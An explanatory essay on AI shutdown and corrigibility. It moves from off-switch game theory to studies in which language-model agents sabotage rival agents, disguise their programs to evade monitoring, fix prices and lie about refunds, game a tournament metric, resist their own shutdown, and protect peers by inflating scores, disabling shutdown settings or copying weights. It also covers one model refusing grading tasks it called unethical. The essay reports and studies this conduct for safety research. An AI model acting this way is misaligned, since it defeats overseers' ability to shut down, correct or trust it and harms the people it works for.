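An agent that ignores interruptions when it learns or plans won't resist them, but it has no reason to want them either. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described an agent that has such a reason, because it wants whatever a certain human wants but isn't sure what that is.

The agent is considering an action worth U to the human. U may be positive or negative, and only the human knows it. The agent can act at once, bypassing the switch, for a payoff of U. It can switch itself off for a payoff of 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the switch.

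Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6. Acting is worth 2 on average, while waiting is worth 5, because a rational human allows the action only when it is good. An agent that is 90% sure the action is good still does better by waiting (9.0 against 8.4). Acting and waiting are worth the same only if the agent is completely certain the action is good.

Deferring works because the human's decision depends on U, the value of the action. If lightning disabled the agent half the time regardless of U, staying exposed would be worth only 1 in the first case, so the agent would do better to protect itself. Thorstad lists the off-switch game among the formal results that researchers have used to argue that shutdown need not be a hard problem.

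### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch, because it has good information about what it is supposed to do and the toddler would probably press the switch for no good reason.

They model a fallible human as someone who allows an action worth u with probability

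1 / (1 + e^(−u/b))

where b measures the human's irrationality. With b = 1, the human allows an action worth 3 about 95% of the time, an action worth 1 about 73% of the time, and a harmful action worth −1 about 27% of the time. As b approaches zero, the mistakes disappear.

Agrawal and colleagues worked out exactly when an agent should wait for such a human. If its belief about U is a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ², it waits when

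|μ| ≤ σ²/(2b)

With σ² = 1 and b = 1, the limit is 0.5. An agent that expects the action to be worth 0.48 waits, and one that expects 0.52 acts. An agent that expects −0.52 switches itself off without asking, which Agrawal and colleagues also count as incorrigible. Doubling the human's irrationality halves the limit.

The proof uses the fact that waiting differs from acting only when the human blocks the action. The advantage of waiting is therefore the average of −u/(1 + e^(u/b)) over the agent's belief about u. This expression is the product of e^(−u/2b) and −u/(e^(u/2b) + e^(−u/2b)). Multiplying the agent's Gaussian belief by the first factor rescales it and moves its centre down by σ²/(2b). The second factor has opposite values at u and −u, so its average over the shifted Gaussian is zero exactly when the new centre is zero, which happens at μ = σ²/(2b). The same argument with signs reversed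 covers negative means.

A designer could therefore make an agent defer more by making it less certain, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence. They also found that extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

The result also assumes that the agent makes only one decision. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a game of 100 rounds with two actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. If the agent proposes the bad action and the human tells it to shut down, it learns that this action is bad, but it can still earn more by staying on and proposing the other one. The problem goes away if the human can also answer "not that, but stay on", because an order to shut down then implies that nothing else is worth doing.

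### Two agents under one human

In the multi-agent version by Agrawal and colleagues, one human oversees all the agents. Each agent chooses, at the same time as the others, whether to take its own action, wait or switch off. Everyone receives the same payoff, but the agents may disagree about what it will be.

If agent 1's action alone is worth u₁ and agent 2's alone is worth u₂, both together are worth f(u₁, u₂), where f is called a composition function. The function might be a sum, or something smaller if the actions interfere with each other.

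An agent is individually corrigible if it would be willing to wait when all the other agents are off, which is the single-agent game again. The definition for a group uses the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no agent can do better by changing only its own. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is an equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, each agent does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching off. (Only equilibria without randomised choices count.)

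### The two advertising campaigns

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a firm considering two advertising campaigns. Agent 1 controls the first and agent 2 the second, and a marketing manager has a kill-switch for both. Each agent can act, which launches its campaign and overrides the switch; wait, which leaves the decision to the manager; or switch off, which scraps its campaign for good.

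If both campaigns run, 40% of the budget goes to the first and 60% to the second, so the profit is

f(u₁, u₂) = 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂

Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other campaign to be worth −0.48, with a variance of 1 for both. The manager knows the true values but makes mistakes, with b = 1.

If both act, agent 1 expects 0.4 × 0.48 − 0.6 × 0.48, or about −0.10. Agent 2 expects about 0.10, because its own campaign gets the larger share. The other payoffs also take the manager's possible decisions into account. Each cell gives agent 1's expected payoff first:

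| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 is off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

Each agent would wait if the other were off, because waiting is worth 0.49 and acting is worth 0.48. Both are therefore individually corrigible, but only by a margin of 0.01.

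Suppose both agents plan to wait. Agent 1 can raise its payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by acting instead. That leaves agent 2 with 0.03, which it can raise to 0.10 by acting too. That lowers agent 1's payoff to −0.10, but going back to waiting would reduce it further, to −0.18. The only equilibrium is for both agents to override the switch, even though each, by its own beliefs, would expect a higher payoff if both waited.

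Agent 1 overrides the switch because the manager might otherwise run only campaign 2, the other agent's campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Survival is not a motive, because each agent's payoff is the firm's profit whether that agent is on or off.

### What an agent adds to the other's action

The manager's mistakes matter more to the pair than to either agent alone. To show why, Agrawal and colleagues look at an agent's marginal contribution, the difference its action makes given that the other agent acts:

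z = f(u₁, u₂) − u₂

They prove the marginal contribution principle, which states that agent 1 is willing to wait while agent 2 acts exactly when it would be willing to wait in a single-agent game where the action was worth z. For the first campaign, z is 0.4(u₁ − u₂), which agent 1 expects to be 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384. If the two values are independent, the variance of z is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, and the limit for waiting is half that, 0.16. For agent 2, the expected contribution is 0.576 and the limit is 0.36. Both agents are over their limits, so both act.

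Sharing the budget makes the agents less willing to wait because it reduces the amount at stake in the manager's decision. Multiplying a value by 0.4 reduces its mean to 40% but its variance to 16%, so the limit falls faster than the mean. Agent 1 would act in response to agent 2 even if it expected campaign 2 to break even, because its expected contribution would be 0.192, above the limit of 0.16. Agent 2's choice depends on its pessimism, since it would wait if it expected the first campaign to break even (0.288, below its limit of 0.36).

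Agent 2 would also stop overriding the switch in response to agent 1 if the manager made fewer mistakes, with b below 0.625. At b = 0.625, the manager would allow a lone campaign worth 1 about 83% of the time, compared with 73% in the example. If the manager never made mistakes, neither agent could lose by waiting, whatever the composition function, because waiting only gives the manager more options, and the manager would always pick the best one.

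### When deference carries over

Individual corrigibility carries over to the group if the value of the actions together is the sum of their separate values. Agent 1's marginal contribution is then u₁ + u₂ − u₂ = u₁, the same as when it is alone. The human's mistakes also separate, so a human choosing among both actions, just one, or neither is as likely to pick each combination as a human who decides on each action separately. Agent 2's behavior therefore doesn't affect whether agent 1 should wait.

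Agrawal and colleagues prove this for any number of agents and any beliefs for which the averages exist. If each campaign had its own budget and didn't affect the other's sales, both agents in the example would wait.

The result can fail if the combined value of the agents' actions differs even slightly from the sum of their separate values. Suppose two actions together are worth an extra 0.15, perhaps because each advertisement makes the other more memorable. An agent that expects its own action to be worth 0.4 defers when alone, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. If the other agent also acts, the first agent expects to contribute 0.55, so it overrides the switch. A penalty of 0.15 for acting together would not make this agent override the switch, but it would lead an agent that expects −0.4 to switch itself off without asking.

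Agrawal and colleagues conclude that corrigibility is not compositional, meaning that a group of corrigible agents need not be corrigible. They call the additive case "knife-edge" and report that the failure also appears when the joint value is, for example, the larger or smaller of the two separate values. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves a similar result about capabilities, that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden goal together even if neither can reach it alone.

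The behaviour is less fragile than "knife-edge" suggests, although the term fairly describes the guarantee. The same bonus of 0.15 makes no difference to an agent that expects its action to be worth 0.1, because the total of 0.25 is still well below the limit. The agents in the campaign example were only 0.02 below it. A designer who knew roughly how much the agents' actions affected each other could leave a larger margin, although that would require less certain agents or a more reliable human.

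### Better supervision can reduce deference

Dable-Heath and colleagues had already studied a related game in which two agents each either choose one of two actions or ask a human to choose for them. They model the human as picking the better action with probability p and the worse one otherwise, following *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017). The agents don't know which of two games they are playing, and the pair counts as corrigible only if the only equilibrium is for both to ask the human.

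In one case, two industrial robots are unsure which of two resources to process. In either game, each robot has a best action whatever the other does. The robots are more willing to ask the human when the human is more reliable.

The pattern changes if one of the two possible games resembles rock-paper-scissors, where the best move depends entirely on the other player's move. For some beliefs, an agent then becomes less willing to ask as the human becomes more reliable. Dable-Heath and colleagues call this counterintuitive and don't fully explain it. The result comes from computing the equilibria of particular games, so it is unclear how common it is. For some combinations of beliefs and human reliability, both agents still ask, and Dable-Heath and colleagues suggest designing systems to stay within those combinations.

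Another example has a defender and an attacker, as in network security. A defending agent might disrupt critical infrastructure to remove an intruder, so its owners would want it to ask a human first. Only the defender can ask. The human sees the attacker's move before answering, and the attacker doesn't know the human is there.

Suppose the defender can isolate a server or leave it running, and is 70% sure that isolating it is right. The right choice is worth 4 and the wrong one 0. Isolating the server is then worth 2.8 on average, and asking a human who is right with probability p is worth 4p, so the defender should ask if p is above 0.7. In the general theorem by Dable-Heath and colleagues, the same comparison applies to unequal stakes and to any belief about the attacker's strategy.

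In the special case where the human is always right, the defender asks whenever it is at all uncertain which reply is better. If the human answers at random or always picks the worse option, asking is never better than the defender's own best choice. This is reassuring about the defender, but it is close to the single-agent result because the attacker plays as if the human didn't exist. An attacker who knew about the human might choose its moves differently.

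### What the models leave out

In all these games a human holds the switch and the agents cannot disable each other, so the results do not show how an agent would respond to a rival's beam in Gathering.

The agents in the multi-agent off-switch game also choose simultaneously, cannot communicate and do not learn. Their beliefs stay fixed even though each knows that the other disagrees, which is a strong assumption for two agents that want the same thing. If the campaign agents revised their beliefs in light of each other's opinions and both came to expect the two campaigns to break even, their expected contributions would be zero, and neither would override the switch in response to the other.

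Dable-Heath and colleagues suggest that learning could also reduce deference, because agents that learn what a fallible human wants may eventually become too certain to defer. For example, a single agent with b = 1 that expects an action to be worth 0.2 waits while its variance is 1. If experience reduces the variance to 0.25, the limit for waiting falls to 0.125 and the agent acts. Here the agent stops deferring because it has learned its task well, rather than because interruptions reduce its reward. Dable-Heath and colleagues propose limiting how far beliefs can move from their starting point, but they have not tested this.

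### Ways to keep a group deferring

Agrawal and colleagues suggest that letting agents move in turn might help, because the first can visibly commit to waiting. In the campaign example, whether this helps depends on who goes first. If agent 1 commits to waiting, agent 2 does better by 0.01 if it also waits, and agent 1 gets 0.39 instead of −0.10. If agent 2 goes first and commits to waiting, agent 1 acts and leaves agent 2 with 0.03. Agent 2 would do better to act immediately, and both would override the switch.

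For some beliefs with the same 40/60 split, there is one equilibrium in which both agents wait and another in which both act. Communication could then help them agree to wait. It would be less useful in the campaign example, because agent 1 would gain by breaking the agreement.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) proves that limited communication can even reduce deference when one agent and a perfectly rational human know different things. In one example, the human knows which version of an operating system is running, and the agent knows which version its code is written for. If the agent always asks before running the code, the average payoff is 1. A human with the older version then blocks everything, because code for the newer version would crash the computer and the human can't tell which code the agent has. If the agent runs code for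 the older version immediately and asks only about code for the newer one, the average rises to 1.75, because the older code now gets to run on the older system. The best policy therefore bypasses the human half the time. The agent can safely leave every decision to the human if it can pass on everything it has observed, but a short message may not be enough.

Another proposal is to reward agents for coordinating on waiting. In the campaign example, a bonus of 0.1 would make waiting the best choice for each agent, whatever the other did. A much larger bonus would lead an agent to ask about campaigns it was nearly sure would fail, and the manager would approve some of them by mistake.

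Agrawal and colleagues also suggest rewards that make each agent take account of its effects on the others. That might help agents with separate interests, but the campaign agents already share one payoff and disagree only about what it will be. The remaining suggestion is to design systems so that the agents' actions are nearly additive, which addresses the cause more directly. For the firm, that would mean separate budgets and campaigns that don't compete for the same customers.

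## Language-model agents that shut down each other's work

In the multi-agent off-switch game, only the human can stop an agent. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents had incompatible instructions and could stop each other's programs. Each run used three copies of one of Anthropic's Claude models.

Anthropic asked each of the three copies to rewrite the same Python program in a different programming language, and didn't tell it about the other two. Each copy worked from its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), but the program was on a fourth machine that all three could change. An agent could therefore finish its work and later find it replaced. Anthropic did 120 four-hour runs per model. It designed the experiment after seeing similar behaviour in real use.

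### From sabotage to truce

All the models soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and they began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own. Agents disabled each other's accounts, ran programs that kept stopping the others' processes, and planted harmful code that looked like another agent's.

The agents were partly disabling each other's work and partly resisting having their own disabled. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its version of the program identify itself as a rival's, so that the rival's monitoring software would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent gave a harmless-looking name to the program it used to stop its rivals' processes, so that the rivals wouldn't find and stop it. The agents were protecting their work, though, and not their own existence. Each agent ran on its own machine, so being locked out of the shared one indefinitely kept it from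 acting there but didn't switch it off.

Anthropic counted a conflict as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one agent refused to take part, and by truce if all of them agreed on a resolution. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours, and 98% of the 120 Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce.

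That figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was, because the Mythos models often locked their rivals out before making peace. In some runs, an agent won by force and then reversed the lockout. One Mythos Preview agent considered cutting off the other two and called this "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed it against an endless conflict that would make the service unusable. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating and can be quicker to use force.

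In many of the successful truces, agents left written apologies, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked a human to step in. Some Mythos 5 agents instead held a tournament to see which language gave the fastest program. In one case, the agent that had been assigned Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. In its reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents lost and gave up their assignments.

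The tournament ended the conflict, but two agents abandoned their users' requests because of a deal the agents had made among themselves, so an agent that cooperates with other agents doesn't necessarily defer to people.

Anthropic suspects that whether agents settle depends on two things. The first is whether a model considers what the others want and how they will react. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this and kept escalating. The second is how a model handles its autonomy. Developers want agents to get past obstacles without help, but also to stop and ask when a situation is ambiguous. The experiment doesn't separate the two factors.

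The test used three copies of one model, so it also doesn't show what would happen between different models. Anthropic found in other tests that copies of one model tend to make the same choice at the same time. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, the agents could talk to each other, but they all settled on the same strategy and defected together. Three copies might therefore escalate together, but they might also find it unusually easy to agree on a truce, so a group of different models could do better or worse.

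### Starving agents on a grid

In an earlier study, *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let language models kill another agent to stay alive. They placed the agents on a 30×30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures that gather food. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stand still, gains 50 from a food source, and dies if it runs out. Agents can also share energy, reproduce, or attack another agent and take its energy. The basic prompt contains these rules but no goal.

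In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food on the grid. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3% of trials.

These percentages appear to come from only six trials per condition, so 83.3% would mean five out of six. They are all multiples of one-sixth, and the averages and standard deviations reported for sharing also fit six trials. The results offer little support for a trend with model size, although Masumori and Ikegami write that aggression emerged only in larger models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro, though Flash is the lighter model.

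The prompt may also have encouraged the models to treat the situation as a struggle for life. Masumori and Ikegami told the models that they could "attack and kill other agents in your local view to get their energy", listed each agent's parent and descendants, and asked for its "thoughts and feelings". They also tried milder wording, such as "attack" without "kill", and saw similar behaviour. The word "kill" is therefore unlikely to have caused the attacks, but the rest of the description could have.

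When the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" was added to the prompt, GPT-4o went from five attacks in six trials to one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from three to none, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at three. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's original aggression may have reflected a genuine survival instinct rather than strategic play. But the drop would also make sense if the model was following whatever story the prompt suggested. And with so few trials, a gap as large as GPT-4o's would appear about 8% of the time even if the sentence had no effect.

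In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. When the route was safe, seven of the eight models complied every time. When the route crossed a poison zone and the prompt warned that entering it would soon kill them, compliance fell from 100% to 33% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most capable models tested, still complied every time.

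Refusing to cross the poison isn't clear evidence of self-preservation either. The models that always complied made only about half as much progress north through the poison as on the safe route, presumably because the poison killed them. A model aiming only to deliver the treasure might also have refused, since it would fail if it died on the way.

All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and developers have since released several newer generations. A more recent simulation, *The Energy Society* (2026), suggests that behaviour under survival pressure depends heavily on the setting. Its agents spend a limited budget on generating text and stop operating when the budget runs out. When the researchers changed the setting from competitive to cooperative, agents began donating to reactivate others, and some deactivated themselves by doing so. This shift in behaviour would be unlikely if the agents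 had a fixed drive to survive.

### The training that Anthropic left out

Comparing models whose training differs in a known way can help show where harsh behaviour comes from. One such comparison involves Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year. The model starts with $500 and is scored on its final bank balance. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing businesses and can message and trade with each other.

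Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three Claude models (Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview) formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. None of this disables a rival, but it shows how the models treat other agents when they compete. Their instructions to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance gave this behaviour some encouragement.

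Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's abilities and safety, says that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in withstanding adversarial agents had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic therefore left this training out of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 didn't show the same misbehaviour in Vending-Bench, but it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. With both models at maximum reasoning effort, its final balance was $2,992, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7.

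In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson slightly overstates the case by writing that the harsh behaviours seen in the Arena disappeared when Anthropic removed this training. Anthropic's explanation refers to Vending-Bench 2, not the Arena, and Andon Labs, which ran both, found that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, although less often. It also threatened price wars, warning in one message that a competitor called Eastport "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom", in effect a threat to put it out of business. When Opus 4.8 did hold back, its reasoning seemed to be about getting caught, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had often given ethical reasons.

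Opus 4.8 differed from Opus 4.7 in other ways, and some of its good behaviour might just reflect weaker business skills. It often left its own machine nearly empty, so it could hardly have controlled anyone else's supplies.

Later results suggest that skill doesn't fully explain harsh behaviour. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 showed some of the earlier behaviour again, planning to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Yet it finished behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena, so a model can behave more harshly without being better at business. It is unclear whether Fable 5 had any of the training that Anthropic left out of Opus 4.8.

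TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the next model, Opus 5, earned a record average of $11,182 in a competitive run while making up supplier bids. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model so far on its automated behavioural audit. A good result on a general audit evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour towards competitors.

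### Why the agents fight

The simplest explanation for the conflict over the Python program is that each agent was protecting its task. At most one of the three migrations could succeed. If a human picked the winner at random, each agent would succeed a third of the time, but an agent that permanently locked out the others would almost certainly succeed. Learning agents that shoot each other over scarce apples have much the same incentive to remove their rivals.

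This explains the lockouts, but not why some Mythos agents then let their rivals back in. An agent that had locked out both rivals had already won, so it had no reason to do this if it cared only about its own migration.

The agents may also have mistaken colleagues for attackers. At first they knew nothing about each other and could see only that their work kept disappearing. On a real server, someone who keeps undoing an agent's work might well be an intruder, and stopping them could be right. In the runs that ended well, agents realised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile, which supports this explanation. It can't explain every case, though, because the Mythos Preview agent that considered a lockout already thought that the others might be colleagues. Anthropic could test the explanation by telling the agents about each other at the start, which should prevent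 most of the fighting if mistaken identity causes most of it.

A third possibility is that models imitate conflicts they have read about. Masumori and Ikegami favour a similar explanation, arguing that human-written text is full of reasoning about survival. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a possible example from another simulation. The prompt stressed personal survival and reproduction but did not tell agents to attack their own kind. One agent still decided that another of its type was its most dangerous competitor and had to be eliminated first. It kept attacking while its target tried to arrange joint hunts with other agents, and a coalition eventually killed the attacker. The attacker may have been drawing on writing about evolution, where the idea that one's own kind are the closest competitors is familiar.

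Imitation is a less convincing explanation for why the migration agents started fighting, because moving a program to another language is ordinary software work. It might explain their methods, since people have written a lot about disguising programs and locking out intruders.

Finally, reinforcement learning may have given the models a general tendency to keep going when they meet obstacles. Anderson warns that as this training becomes more aggressive, small mistakes in assigning tasks could cause surprising conflicts even between agents that are supposed to cooperate. Training agents to withstand exploitation might also make them more committed to their current goal and less corrigible.

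The Vending-Bench comparison makes it plausible that training affects how models treat other agents, but the specific training that Anthropic removed can't have caused the migration conflict, because Opus 4.8 didn't have it and still sabotaged its rivals. A broader habit of working around obstacles is a more plausible cause. In a separate test with computer tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was less likely than earlier Claude models to force a workaround. Opus 4.8 also settled its conflicts faster than Opus 4.6, which is consistent with this explanation, but the two models differ in too many ways to confirm it.

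The evidence best supports the first two explanations together. Incompatible tasks gave the agents a reason to interfere with each other, and their assumption that the interference was deliberate made them escalate. Reinforcement learning may well have made both steps more likely, but nobody has shown this for the migration conflict.

### How the results fare on the four conditions

| Study and behaviour | No reward term | Grows with training, or is missing without the incentive | Fades when being disabled costs nothing | Aimed at the threat |
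|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: sabotaging rivals and hiding one's own programs | Yes in the experiment, unknown for earlier training | Not tested | Not tested | Yes |
| Masumori and Ikegami: attacking when there is no food | Yes in the experiment, unknown for earlier training | Not tested | Not tested | No, the threat is starvation |
| Masumori and Ikegami: refusing to cross poison | Yes in the experiment, unknown for earlier training | Not tested | Partly, because most models comply on a safe route | Yes, but the threat isn't an agent |
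| Andon Labs: cartels and pressure on competitors | Yes, but the prompt asks for profit by any means | Partly, because less of it appeared without certain training | Not tested | No threat of being disabled |

The migration conflict is the best evidence so far that an agent will defend itself against a particular rival's attempts to disable it. An agent that disguises its program to get past a rival's monitoring software is responding to that rival, and a count of shots in Gathering can't show such a response. However, the models acquired this behaviour before the experiment. We don't know which parts of their earlier training rewarded something similar, so the first condition is met only within the experiment.

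The evidence also comes mostly from Claude models. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models from several developers, partly in scenarios where a model could undermine other agents. It found that differences in capability alone didn't explain how risky the models were.

Anthropic could easily test the third condition by automatically restoring each agent's access and work within seconds, which would make the lockouts and stopped processes harmless. Agents that were only protecting their tasks should stop hiding their programs once they noticed that the disruptions didn't last. If they kept hiding them and locking each other out, a habit from earlier training would be the more likely cause.

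## Language-model agents that protect another agent from shutdown

In another group of experiments, a person or a company rule calls for one model to be shut down, and a second model does the work that leads to the shutdown. The second model is usually in no danger, unlike the agents that fought over one Python program, which each had work to lose. Some models still interfere to protect the first model, which researchers call peer-preservation.

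The rewards in a game like Gathering wouldn't predict that one agent would protect another from shutdown. An agent that keeps its own apples has no reason to rescue a rival from a time-out, although one that shares a team's reward has reason to rescue a productive teammate. But in the main experiments the threatened model is usually failing at its job, so a team that wanted results would let it be shut down. The tests also end before a rescued model could help its rescuer in return.

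### Six tasks at a fictional company

The main study, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and three from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7). Each model worked for a fictional AI company called OpenBrain, where it either evaluated another model or looked after the server that held the other model's weights.

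| Task | What faithful work leads to | What counts as protecting the peer |
|---|---|---|
| Grade a year of financial results from A to C | A grade of C, which triggers the peer's shutdown | Giving a better grade |
| Score 20 of the peer's answers | A score below the threshold for keeping the peer | Inflating the score |
| Score the answers, with access to the shutdown settings | A low score and unchanged settings | Turning the shutdown off |
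| Score the answers and carry out the shutdown, with and without monitoring | The same behaviour in both versions | Behaving honestly only when monitored |
| Move recently updated files off a server that is about to close | The peer's weights, which are older, stay behind | Moving the weights anyway |
| Delete files to free space on that server | The peer's weights are lost | Copying the weights to another server |

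The instructions never mentioned protecting the peer. The model learned how well the two had worked together from a record that gave a good peer a trust score of 9.5 out of ten, a neutral one 5.2 and a bad one 2.1. In one version, the model came across this record in a company file. In another, the prompt also described the relationship, and in a third, the model retrieved a summary from its memory before starting work.

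Potter and colleagues included a control in two of their measures. They subtracted a baseline rate for inflated grades, and they compared the monitored and unmonitored versions for selective honesty. Their figures for changing the shutdown settings and for copying weights are the raw share of runs in which the model did so.

### How often the models intervened

All eight models protected peers to some degree. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a good peer in 99.7% of runs. Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97% of runs. In one run, it changed the date on the weights file so the file would qualify to be moved.

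Models protected good peers considerably more than bad ones, although they gave bad peers some protection too. This comparison is more informative than the highest rates because a model might rescue any large file from a server that is about to close, whether or not the file contains another model, and a raw rate would count that as peer-preservation. The file is the same whichever record the model has read, so any difference in how often it rescues good and bad peers must come from the record.

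Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly. It refused tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, called them "unethical", and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. The work didn't get done, but the person in charge knew why and could give it to someone else. They would have had no such warning if the model had quietly inflated a score.

Potter and colleagues also ran the weight-copying tasks in Gemini CLI and OpenCode, two tools that companies use to run agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copied weights there too, so the behaviour doesn't depend on the researchers' own software, although the scenario was still invented.

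### An independent replication

A separate team repeated the tests on five of the eight models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and type of peer. In most of the tasks, models again gave better peers more protection. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the originals, but some of those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got different results when they reran Gemini 3 Flash in their own unchanged set-up, so Google may have altered the model since the original tests. The 99.7% figure may therefore no longer hold, even for Gemini 3 Flash.

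The replication tested only behaviours for which the original study had found statistically significant effects. That is reasonable with 50 runs, but it provides little evidence about the weaker effects.

Its most useful addition was a test that replaced the threatened model with a human employee who would be fired after a low score, while keeping the history of the relationship the same. Across four models, the human and the AI did not receive significantly different protection. A separate check confirmed that the models correctly identified which of the two they were grading. If each comparison used 50 runs, it could have missed a gap of up to about 20 percentage points, so the results support only the claim that the models protected the human and the AI about equally. The comparison covers only grading, since a person has no weights to copy.

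Among five Qwen3.5 models with between 2 billion and 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), the larger ones generally protected peers less, but the rates didn't fall steadily with size. The smallest model often didn't look up its history with the peer, so the team had to add a reminder, which raised the share of runs in which it did from about 46% to 99%. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect peers more, but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 protect them less.

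The team also tested one small model, OLMo-3-7B, at three points late in its training. The rates of the four kinds of misbehaviour added up to 16.3% after fine-tuning on examples, 17.5% after training on preferences between answers, and 15.1% in the final version. Copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, while selective honesty rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. So the later training changed how this model protected peers more than how often it protected them. The model already had the tendency after fine-tuning on examples, and the team couldn't test earlier versions because the untuned model can't use tools.

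### A peer can make a model resist its own shutdown

Potter and colleagues also tested how models responded to their own shutdown. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 1% of runs without a peer and in an average of 31% of runs with one. Gemini 3 Flash's written reasoning included the concern that its peer would "lose its partner".

In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang found an even larger effect in a controlled experiment with GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. Each model evaluated itself with no mention of a peer, evaluated itself with a peer present, and evaluated a peer. Adding the peer raised GPT-4o's resistance to its own shutdown from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. These figures measure self-preservation, and Yang found peer-preservation as a separate behaviour. Some models overrode the shutdown strategically, some refused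 on ethical grounds and some complied fully.

Without a peer, the models resisted shutdown at rates of only 1% and 2%, which suggests that they have little drive to keep themselves running in this setting. It's less clear why they resist more when there is a peer. Describing a peer to the model also describes a relationship, which makes the scenario more like a story about partners. To test whether the effect requires another AI, an experimenter could give the model an equally long history with a human colleague or an ordinary piece of software.

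### The Stuttgart and Oxford study

In autumn 2026, Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller, Christopher Summerfield and Thilo Hagendorff published a study that the University of Stuttgart lists as *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems*. AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026), which draws on the German newspaper Bild, describes agents assigned to monitor another system and switch it off if necessary. In 38.3% of cases, agents tried to prevent the shutdown, for example by altering the shutdown script or deleting important files. Some discussed how to do this without setting off a warning.

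Sabotage was more common when more agents took part and when the shutdown looked more final. One agent compared switching off another system to "murder" if doing so destroyed data tied to that system's context, memory or identity.

Press accounts differ on whose shutdown the agents sabotaged. According to the headline of Stuttgarter Zeitung's interview with Hagendorff, *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026), it was their own. The 38.3% could include sabotage of both their own shutdown and another agent's, since AOinform also mentions agents that claimed a right to self-defence. Until that is settled, the figure shouldn't be treated as comparable to the rates from the other studies.

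### Loyalty or reluctance to harm

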